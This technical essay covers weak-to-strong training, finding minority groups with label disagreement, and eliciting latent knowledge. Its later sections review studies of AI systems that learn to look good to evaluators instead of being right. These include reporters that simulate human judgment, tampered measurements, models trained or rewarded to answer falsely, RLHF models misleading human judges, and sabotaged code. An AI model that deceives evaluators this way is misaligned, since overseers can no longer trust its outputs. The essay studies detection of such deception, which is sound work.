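*Just Train Twice* reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 72.6% with ordinary training, 78.0% with Nam and colleagues' method, 86.7% with its own two-stage method, and 91.4% with group DRO, which directly minimizes the loss on the worst group and requires a group label for every training image. LaBonte and colleagues reached 93.0%.

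That last figure is high in large part because of the held-out data. Half of the held-out Waterbirds images in each class come from the minority group, so there was little need to search for them, and choosing images at random already gave 91.1%. CelebA is a better test because its held-out photographs are as imbalanced as its training photographs. Disagreement gave 83.9% there and random choice 80.2%, with far more variation between runs. On a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, random choice did slightly better (80.5% against 79.1%).

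None of the three methods uses group labels in training, but all three used them to choose settings for the Waterbirds results. *Just Train Twice* reports that when settings were tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% for its own two-stage method and to 44.1% for the method by Nam and colleagues. A validation set of 119 images with group labels was enough to restore the two-stage method's performance, but with about 60 images its worst-group accuracy was only 76.0%.

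An example that is hard for a network to fit may be rare or mislabelled. Nam and colleagues point out that networks are also slow to learn mislabelled examples. LaBonte and colleagues suspect that selecting misclassified examples picks out the noisiest ones, whereas disagreement picks out the most uncertain. On the online comments, selecting misclassified examples gave a worst-group accuracy of only 62.7%. Wrong labels are uncommon in ground-truth data but common in weak-to-strong training, where they may be concentrated in the minority group.

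### Disagreement between student and supervisor

In weak-to-strong training, it is natural to compare the supervisor's label with the student's prediction. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images in two classes, and 5% of the images belong to the minority group. The supervisor mislabels half of the minority group (250 images) and 5% of the majority group (475 images). The table shows where three possible students would disagree with the supervisor.

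| Student | Disagreements in the minority | Disagreements in the majority | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects every error | 250 | 475 | 34% |
| Copies 80% of minority errors and 20% of the others, adds none | 50 | 380 | 12% |
| Labels every image by its background | 250 | 475 | 34% |

If the student corrects all of the supervisor's errors, the disagreements contain about seven times as many minority images as a random sample of the same size. If it copies most of the minority errors, as it may when both models learned the same shortcut in pretraining, they contain only a little over twice as many. The search therefore works worst where the student most needs help. In the second case, it misses 200 of the supervisor's 250 minority errors because the two models agree on those images.

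A student that classifies images by their background disagrees with the supervisor as often in each group as a perfect student does. It is right on the whole majority group, so it corrects the supervisor's 475 errors there. It is wrong on the whole minority group, where it repeats the supervisor's 250 errors and disagrees with the 250 correct labels. A perfect student corrects those 250 errors. Both students therefore disagree with the supervisor on 725 images, 34% of them from the minority group.

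### Upweighting when the labels may be wrong

With weak labels, the effect of upweighting disagreements depends on which of the two models was wrong. Suppose one of these students trains again on the same weak labels, with each disagreement counted ten times. A correct label matches the bird. A wrong label matches the background if the image is from a minority group, and matches neither the bird nor the background if it is from a majority group.

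| Training data | Labels that fit the bird | Labels that fit the background | Share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image counted once | 9,275 | 9,275 | 7% |
| Disagreements of the perfect student counted ten times | 9,275 | 11,525 | 44% |
| Disagreements of the background student counted ten times | 11,525 | 9,275 | 30% |

For the student that relies on the background, upweighting helps in one respect, because the extra weight falls on minority images that the supervisor labelled correctly. For the perfect student it hurts, because it makes the background the better predictor of the labels. In both cases it also gives more weight to the supervisor's 475 errors in the majority group. Someone without true labels cannot tell which row applies, and so cannot know whether upweighting will help.

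Upweighting is fragile even when only the group labels are wrong. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analysed a linear classifier trained on examples with correct class labels but some wrong group labels. They proved that the benefit of upweighting shrinks steadily as more group labels are wrong, and disappears when half are wrong.

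Even a small error rate in the group assignments matters because the majority group is so large. If 10% of assignments are wrong and the minority makes up 5% of the data, then 4.5% of all examples are correctly marked as minority and 9.5% are wrongly marked. Only about a third of the marked examples belong to the minority group, roughly the same share as among the perfect student's disagreements. But the examples that Stromberg and colleagues upweight by mistake still have correct class labels, so they mostly dilute the correction. Weak labels can be wrong, so upweighting them can push the student in the wrong direction.

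### What a few true labels add

The method of LaBonte and colleagues avoids this problem because it does not require knowing which of the two models is right. They use disagreement to choose which examples get true labels, and train only on those labels. They also proved, for a simple linear model, that disagreement is higher on minority examples whichever of the two models relies more on the spurious feature. This matters in practice because, on the online comments, the finished network did worse on the worst group than its early copy.

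In the invented example, true labels for 20 randomly chosen disagreements would distinguish the two students that look alike. About seven of the images would come from the minority group. The perfect student would be right on all 20, while the student that uses the background would be wrong on those seven. Twenty images drawn from the whole dataset would include one minority image on average, with a 36% chance of including none.

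For the student that copies most minority errors, 20 labelled disagreements would include two or three minority images on average, with an 8% chance of none. They would also make the student look more accurate than it is, because it is right on every image where it disagrees with its supervisor. Its 200 copied minority errors are among the 9,570 images on which the models agree, about one in 48. Part of the labelling budget therefore has to go to images where the models agree, even though most of those labels will only confirm their shared prediction.

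### Learning when to believe the supervisor

True labels from a related dataset can also help predict where the supervisor is wrong. *Trust Functions* trains a small network, the trust function, that takes the supervisor's internal activations at the last token of its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

1. The supervisor answers questions from a dataset with true labels, and the trust function learns to predict which answers are right.
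2. The supervisor labels a new dataset, for which the student has no true labels.
3. The trust function scores these weak labels, and the student trains only on those with the highest scores.

The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations, on competition mathematics and on chess puzzles. For the multiple-choice questions, they trained the trust function on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and then used it to score answers to five other question sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the pairs with the largest difference in size. Within each row, all the trained students learned from the same number of examples.

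| Task | Supervisor → student (billions of parameters) | Supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | OLMo2, 1 → 13 | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen3, 0.6 → 14 | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7 → 8 | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess | OLMo2, 1 → 13 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
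| Chess | Qwen3, 0.6 → 14 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Selecting trusted labels beat selecting random ones in every row, and four of the five students came within a point of training on true labels or did better. The improvement was six points for the OLMo2 student on multiple choice but only about one for the Qwen3 student, which had learned nearly as much from random weak labels. On chess, the OLMo2 student was still 13 points behind training on true labels.

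The researchers also tried keeping only the multiple-choice questions on which two supervisors agreed, but agreement was a weaker guide to good labels. The largest OLMo2 student scored 76.7%, about four points lower than with the trust function. The three largest Qwen3 students did slightly worse than they did with random weak labels.

In the Qwen3 chess experiment, the student surprisingly did better with selected weak labels than with true ones. Most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles, since the student still scored 43.6% when the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions. The official solution is also not always the best move. The chess program Stockfish rated many of the trusted moves that differed from the solution as stronger, so an answer that disagrees with a "true" label is not always wrong.

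A trust function needs far more true labels than an output layer, for which 20 can be enough. On chess, the trust function's AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. The labels can come from another dataset, but only one of a similar kind. A trust function trained on MMLU had an average AUC of 0.92 on the five other sets of multiple-choice questions, while one trained on chess had an AUC of 0.56 on them, little better than guessing.

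The effect on minority groups is an open question, and *Trust Functions* lists the possible suppression of particular groups as a topic for future work. The trust function preferred easier chess puzzles, which gives some reason for concern. In the invented example with 10,000 images, a perfect trust function that kept 9,275 labels would keep the 250 correct ones from the minority group. Suppose instead that the function could detect only whether the bird and the background match. It would rank every majority image above every minority image, because the supervisor is right on 95% of the majority and 50% of the minority. The 9,275 labels it kept would then include no minority images, but 95% of them would be correct. The chess puzzles selected for Qwen3 had the same share of correct labels, so a whole group could be missing even when the overall share is high.

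Measuring the share of wrong labels separately for each group would reveal more, but it is expensive. The paper describes a way to set the trust threshold from a small labelled sample, using an upper bound on the share of wrong labels among those selected:

upper bound = share of wrong labels in the sample + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of labelled examples above the threshold, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. To guarantee at most 10% wrong labels with δ = 0.05, n must be about 150 even if none of the labels in the sample is wrong. The same guarantee for a minority group that makes up 5% of the selected examples would take about 3,000 labels, unless there is another way to find that group.

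### An error that every supervisor makes

Adding supervisors gives more disagreements to examine, but an error that every supervisor makes causes no disagreement. Let f be the true answer, and let two supervisors answer g₁ = f + e₁ and g₂ = f + e₂. The difference between their answers is e₁ − e₂, so any part of the error they share cancels out. For example, if every supervisor labels a gull in a forest as a landbird, comparing their answers will not flag that image.

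Li and Cai show that unlimited unlabelled data does not help, because it fits different versions of the truth equally well. If we add any function h to the true answer and subtract it from every supervisor's error, the supervisors' predictions stay the same. So does everything computed from those predictions, including every student trained on them.

They construct an example in which the two versions call for different decisions. Let u, z and v be independent features, each equal to +1 or −1 with the same probability. The supervisors answer

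g₁ = 2u + z + v and g₂ = −2u + z − v

The student learns by least squares and can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from the first supervisor. The true answer is either ½u + v or −½u − v. The table gives mean squared errors for the first supervisor and its student.

| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
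| Student's gain | −1 | +3 |
| Best weight on this supervisor when combining both | 5/8 | 3/8 |

If the truth is ½u + v, the supervisor is off by 1.5u + z. Because the features are independent, its mean squared error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. The student is also missing v, which adds 1. For the second supervisor, the two columns are swapped.

Training on the first supervisor's labels therefore makes things worse in one case and much better in the other. A procedure without true labels gets the same data in both cases, so in at least one of them it will be wrong half the time or more about whether the student beats its supervisor. Choosing how to combine the supervisors is less of a problem here, because equal weights give the student an error of 2.25 in both cases, compared with 2 for the best weights.

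A single exact true label would show which of the two candidate truths is correct, because they always have opposite signs. Real labels are noisy, so more are needed, but Li and Cai find that the number does not have to grow with the size of the student's representation. The number needed to choose weights depends on how many independent differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, which is at most the number of supervisors minus one. Outside knowledge can replace some labels. If we know that the student can represent the truth exactly, its average error in this linear setting can't exceed its supervisor's, although the best weights can still be unknown.

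The formulas for gains and weights assume squared error and a linear student, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data. The basic limit applies to any kind of student, because a student's predictions depend on the inputs and the weak labels, which don't change when the unseen true labels do.

Their analysis also assumes that the true labels go to randomly chosen examples, and they show that such labels can miss rare cases. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so there is a 31% chance that 100 randomly chosen examples include none of them. If these images were as common among disagreements as in the error set in *Just Train Twice*, 20 labeled disagreements would include none of them only about 1% of the time. But images that the student and all its supervisors get wrong in the same way won't be among the disagreements. Someone who suspects that the models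 rely on the background can still search directly for images such as gulls in forests and label them.

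## Rare cases where an answer looks good but is not

Minority examples are harder to find when the spurious feature is the labeller's approval. Suppose a student learns from an evaluator's ratings of a model's answers. The spurious feature is "looks good to the evaluator", and the true label is "is good". The minority group is the set of answers on which the two differ. The evaluator cannot pick these out, because a bad answer that the evaluator recognised as bad would no longer look good.

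If the evaluator's judgment of an answer differs from the answer's actual quality in 2% of cases, and those cases are the minority group, a student that predicts the evaluator perfectly is right on 98% of answers overall but on none of the minority group.

### Why reweighting cannot help

Most of the supervisors in earlier sections labelled some minority examples correctly. In this section, every weak label in the minority group is wrong, as with the supervisor that outputs s in the two-feature example. The table shows how reweighting affects 10,000 rated answers, 200 of them in the minority group.

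| Training data | Labels that fit "is good" | Labels that fit "looks good" |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer counted once | 98% | 100% |
| Minority group counted ten times | 83% | 100% |
| Minority group removed | 100% | 100% |

Reweighting the answers cannot make "is good" a better predictor of the ratings than "looks good". Removing the minority group makes the two predict the ratings equally well, and which one the student learns then depends on its pretraining. But someone would first have to find the 200 answers in that group, and if the student predicts the evaluator perfectly, there are no disagreements between them to search.

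Held-out ratings are as poor a guide here as held-out weak labels are when the supervisor relies on the background. A student that always recognised good answers would match only 98% of the ratings.

When good answers are rare, a large share of the answers an evaluator approves can be bad, even if its error rate is only 2%. Suppose that on a hard task 2% of answers are good, another 2% only look good, and the evaluator approves both groups and correctly rejects the rest. It is right 98% of the time, but half of the answers it approves are bad.

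### Reporting the truth or predicting the evaluator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described this problem for AI systems that know more than the people who train them. In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault from thieves. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences might produce a normal-looking video even though the diamond is gone. A model that predicts such a video correctly presumably represents what happened to the diamond, so Christiano and colleagues ask how to train it to report this.

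The obvious method is to add a component, the reporter, that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they are confident of the answers, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator takes what the predictor represents about the world and puts it into human terms.
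- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

If the people labelling the training data make no mistakes, the direct translator and the simulator give the same answers and have the same loss. When the labellers do make mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a translator that is equally confident in all its answers has an average cross-entropy of at least 0.098, while the simulator's can fall to zero. Cleaning the labels therefore removes the simulator's advantage but gives no reason to expect training to produce the translator.

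*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Its example is an AI system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about these measurements, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend on whether the sun shone. An honest system would give its best guess about the sunshine. A system that instead gave whatever answer the developers would evaluate as true would do equally well on the training objective.

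The theorem shows that honesty cannot be guaranteed, but it does not show that honesty is unlikely. Training might still favour the honest system because it is simpler or closer to what pretraining produced. The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal activations, and most of the experiments have used such methods.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes training a model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is each time, and asking it in deployment for the judgment of an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model extrapolating beyond the evaluators it has seen. The model has a trend to follow if better evaluators catch some of the mistakes that worse ones miss, but if all of them miss the same 2%, their judgments contain no evidence of it.

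### Measurements that are positive when the outcome is not

For *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four text datasets to test whether a model's internal activations reveal such cases. Each example has a true outcome and several yes-or-no measurements of it. In the trusted part of the data, which represents situations people understand, the measurements always match the outcome. In the untrusted part, the measurements are sometimes all positive even though the outcome is negative. Roger and colleagues call these examples "fake positives", and use "real positives" for examples where the measurements and the outcome are all positive.

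The task is to tell real positives from fake ones without true labels for the untrusted part. The score is the AUC for ranking the real ones higher.

| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Training examples | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a "diamond" object is still in a list after some code has run | Three properties of the list | 25,000 | 8% |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI system in a story will reach its profit target, according to GPT-4 | Three checks by an auditor in the story | 3,825 | 13% |
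| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Three properties of a rewritten version | 5,313 | 2% |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Its test cases | 113,560 | 4.5% |

The text properties come closest to the 2% case. Real positives make up only 20% of that training set, so about one in eleven examples with all-positive measurements is fake.

One of the more successful techniques looks for signs that something has interfered with a measurement:

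1. Fine-tune a language model to predict all the measurements.
2. Collect the untrusted examples whose measurements contradict one another, since at least one of these measurements must be wrong.
3. Train a linear probe on the model's activations to tell these examples from trusted ones.
4. Apply the probe to untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive, and treat those that resemble the contradictory ones as suspect.

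On the generated stories, this technique did best but fell far short of a probe trained on true labels, which was nearly perfect. A probe fine-tuned on the trusted stories alone had an AUC well below 0.5, so it tended to rank fake positives above real ones. On the text properties, the technique did notably better than simple baselines but again fell well short of training on true labels. On the diamond data, four techniques beat the baselines, but the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about whether they came close to a probe trained on true labels.

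On function correctness, no technique closed much of the gap, and the simple baselines did better than the more elaborate methods. This dataset most resembles a problem developers already face. It was also the hardest for the models, which predicted individual test results with an AUC of only 0.77. Models that predict test results this poorly probably contain little information about a program's correctness for the techniques to find.

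The technique also needs measurements that sometimes disagree. A single verdict from one evaluator can't provide this, and neither can several evaluators who are always fooled by the same answers.

### Models trained to answer wrongly in one context

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made sure that their models had learned the right answers. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, for a total of 96. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a plausible but wrong rule when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepts an answer to an addition problem if its first digit is one too high. For sentence pairs, his labels depend on whether the second sentence contains a negation word, a well-known spurious feature in such data.

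Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In the most demanding test, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This test represents a situation where people can check easy answers, but neither their judgment nor the model's output can be trusted on hard ones.

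| Probe, tested on hard questions | AUC |
|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's labels, tested in his contexts (floor) | 0.53 |
| Best method, trained on Alice's easy questions, tested in Bob's contexts | 0.79 |
| Trained on true labels, tested in Alice's contexts (ceiling) | 0.87 |

The best probe recovered 75% of the gap, and 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training. Results varied widely around the average, from 40% on science questions to 92% on review sentiment.

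Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Two unsupervised methods rarely made this mistake, but they recovered only 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, and only 15% and 36% when trained on all the questions.

Fine-tuning taught the models the correct answers in Alice's contexts, which probably made the truth easy to find in their activations. A student that sees only a flawed evaluator's ratings has to have learned the correct answers in pretraining.

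In a second approach, Mallen and colleagues tried to detect untrustworthy outputs rather than recover the right answer. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and flagged examples far from its centre. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of 0.95, but its AUC on science questions was only 0.75.

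Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many more detectors in a follow-up, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. They think the approach may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably require better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

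Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had more success with a narrower secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a model to hint at a secret word without stating it. They could uncover the word both by analysing the model's activations and by methods that used only its outputs. However, they knew that there was a secret and that it was a single word. Someone looking for misjudged answers would not know which answers to examine or what the mistake was.

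### Probes fitted only where the two answers agree

Like the reporter in the vault, a probe trained on trusted examples could learn to read either the true answer or the approved answer, because the two are identical on those examples and the labels fit both.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolated this in a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally but reverse for a rival. The prescribed answer therefore always matches the truth on ally prompts and is always its opposite on rival prompts. If a probe trained only on ally prompts has an AUC of a for the truth on rival prompts, its AUC for the prescribed answer on those prompts is exactly 1 − a.

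A Gemma model learned through rewards to answer every rival falsely. At the final layer, a probe trained on allies ranked the rival examples by truth almost perfectly in reverse, with an AUC of 0.006. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with true labels for both, had an AUC of 1.000. The activations therefore still contained the truth, although the first probe appeared to show that it was gone.

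A probe can do well on trusted examples and still fail on others. Jayabahu compared two probes in a Llama model that were both right on every held-out ally example. On the same set of rival examples, one probe had an AUC of 0.986 for the truth and the other had an AUC of 0.080.

The game is much easier than judging real answers, because the prompt states the bit and the probe may just read a copy of it. The better probe also had about twice as many training examples, so its advantage does not come only from separating the two labels. Even so, the result shows why true labels from the minority group are valuable. Reversing the first probe's predictions would have made it nearly perfect, but nobody could know to reverse them without at least some rival examples with true labels.

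Probing middle layers may partly avoid this problem. In most of the models that Jayabahu examined layer by layer, including all those whose final-layer probe was reversed, the probe trained on allies predicted the truth perfectly at some earlier layer. This agrees with the earlier results on Alice and Bob, but choosing the layer safely again requires true labels from cases where truth and output differ.

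### Human evaluators after training on approval

In all these experiments, researchers decided in advance where truth and approval would differ. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often real evaluators were wrong before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns to imitate human ratings, and a language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

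The language models had 7 billion parameters and performed two tasks. In the first, they chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for their choice. One reward model for this task was trained on judgments of such arguments, and another on general chat preferences. In the second, the language models wrote programs and were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which stood in for a human check. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

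| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly changed. These figures suggest that 2% is an optimistic estimate of how often "looks good" and "is good" differ, at least on hard tasks when evaluators have little time. Evaluators of the first model in the table did worse than chance. The minority fraction also isn't fixed, because training on approval changes which answers the evaluators see.

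Wen and colleagues also tested a probe that had detected a sabotaged model's flawed programs with an AUC of 0.993. It did little better than chance on their own model. The sabotaged model had learned when to write flawed code, whereas a model that simply fails at a problem may have no internal sign that its program is wrong.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) question how much the study reveals about ordinary training. They examined the study's code and found that the reward models for the question task were never given the passage. The language model was given only the beginning, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The models could therefore learn little about correctness, but the language model could still learn to sound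 convincing.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, full passages and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy was barely above chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know how often the retrained model's remaining errors would convince people. They also left the programming result largely untested, although about 30% of the programming problems had also been cut short.

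In the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the team behind the original study replies that withholding the passage is realistic because people with limited time cannot check long documents either. That fairly describes some evaluators, but it does not justify withholding the passage from the model being trained. The study is best read as evidence about what happens when neither the evaluator nor the model has enough information, and it is weak evidence about how often RLHF produces misleading answers when the model could have learned to be right.

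### The cost of checking

All these methods eventually depend on someone who can establish whether an answer is good. If 2% of answers look good but are not, an expert auditing answers at random would need 2,500 audits on average to find 50 such cases (50/0.02), and about 3,100 for a 95% chance of finding at least 50. A method that raised their share among the audited answers sevenfold, to 14%, would reduce the average to about 360. At an hour per audit, this would cut the average time from about 62 weeks of full-time work to about nine.

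Fifty cases give only a rough estimate. If a student is right on half of them, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. But the cases could also be used to retrain the student's output layer, since LaBonte and colleagues retrained one with as few as 20 true labels.

Some of the reduction in audits comes simply from skipping answers the evaluator rejects, since only approved answers can look good without being good. If the evaluator approves half of all answers, this doubles the share of audited answers that look good but are not, from 2% to 4%, and halves the number of audits needed, from 2,500 to 1,250.

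The number of audits depends on both the detector's AUC and how many answers it flags. The next table uses AUCs of 0.79 and 0.95, from the experiments with Alice and Bob, purely as examples. Its figures apply when the detector's scores for good and misjudged answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, and experts audit only flagged answers.

| Detector's AUC | Share of the misjudged answers it flags | Misjudged answers among those flagged | Audits to find 50 |
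|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 2% | 2,500 |
| 0.79 | 50% | 7% | 670 |
| 0.79 | 20% | 15% | 340 |
| 0.95 | 80% | 19% | 260 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 51% | 100 |

If even a mediocre detector flags only the most suspicious answers, the share of misjudged answers can be seven times as high among them as in the whole pool. The detector then misses four fifths of the misjudged answers, and finding 50 of them requires a pool of about 12,500 answers.

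The answers a detector misses probably differ from those it finds, because they leave no trace in the model's activations. In the original example, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 that flags 80% of the 200 misjudged answers would leave the other 40 among about 9,200 unflagged answers. An expert auditing these at random would need to check about 230 on average to find one of the 40.
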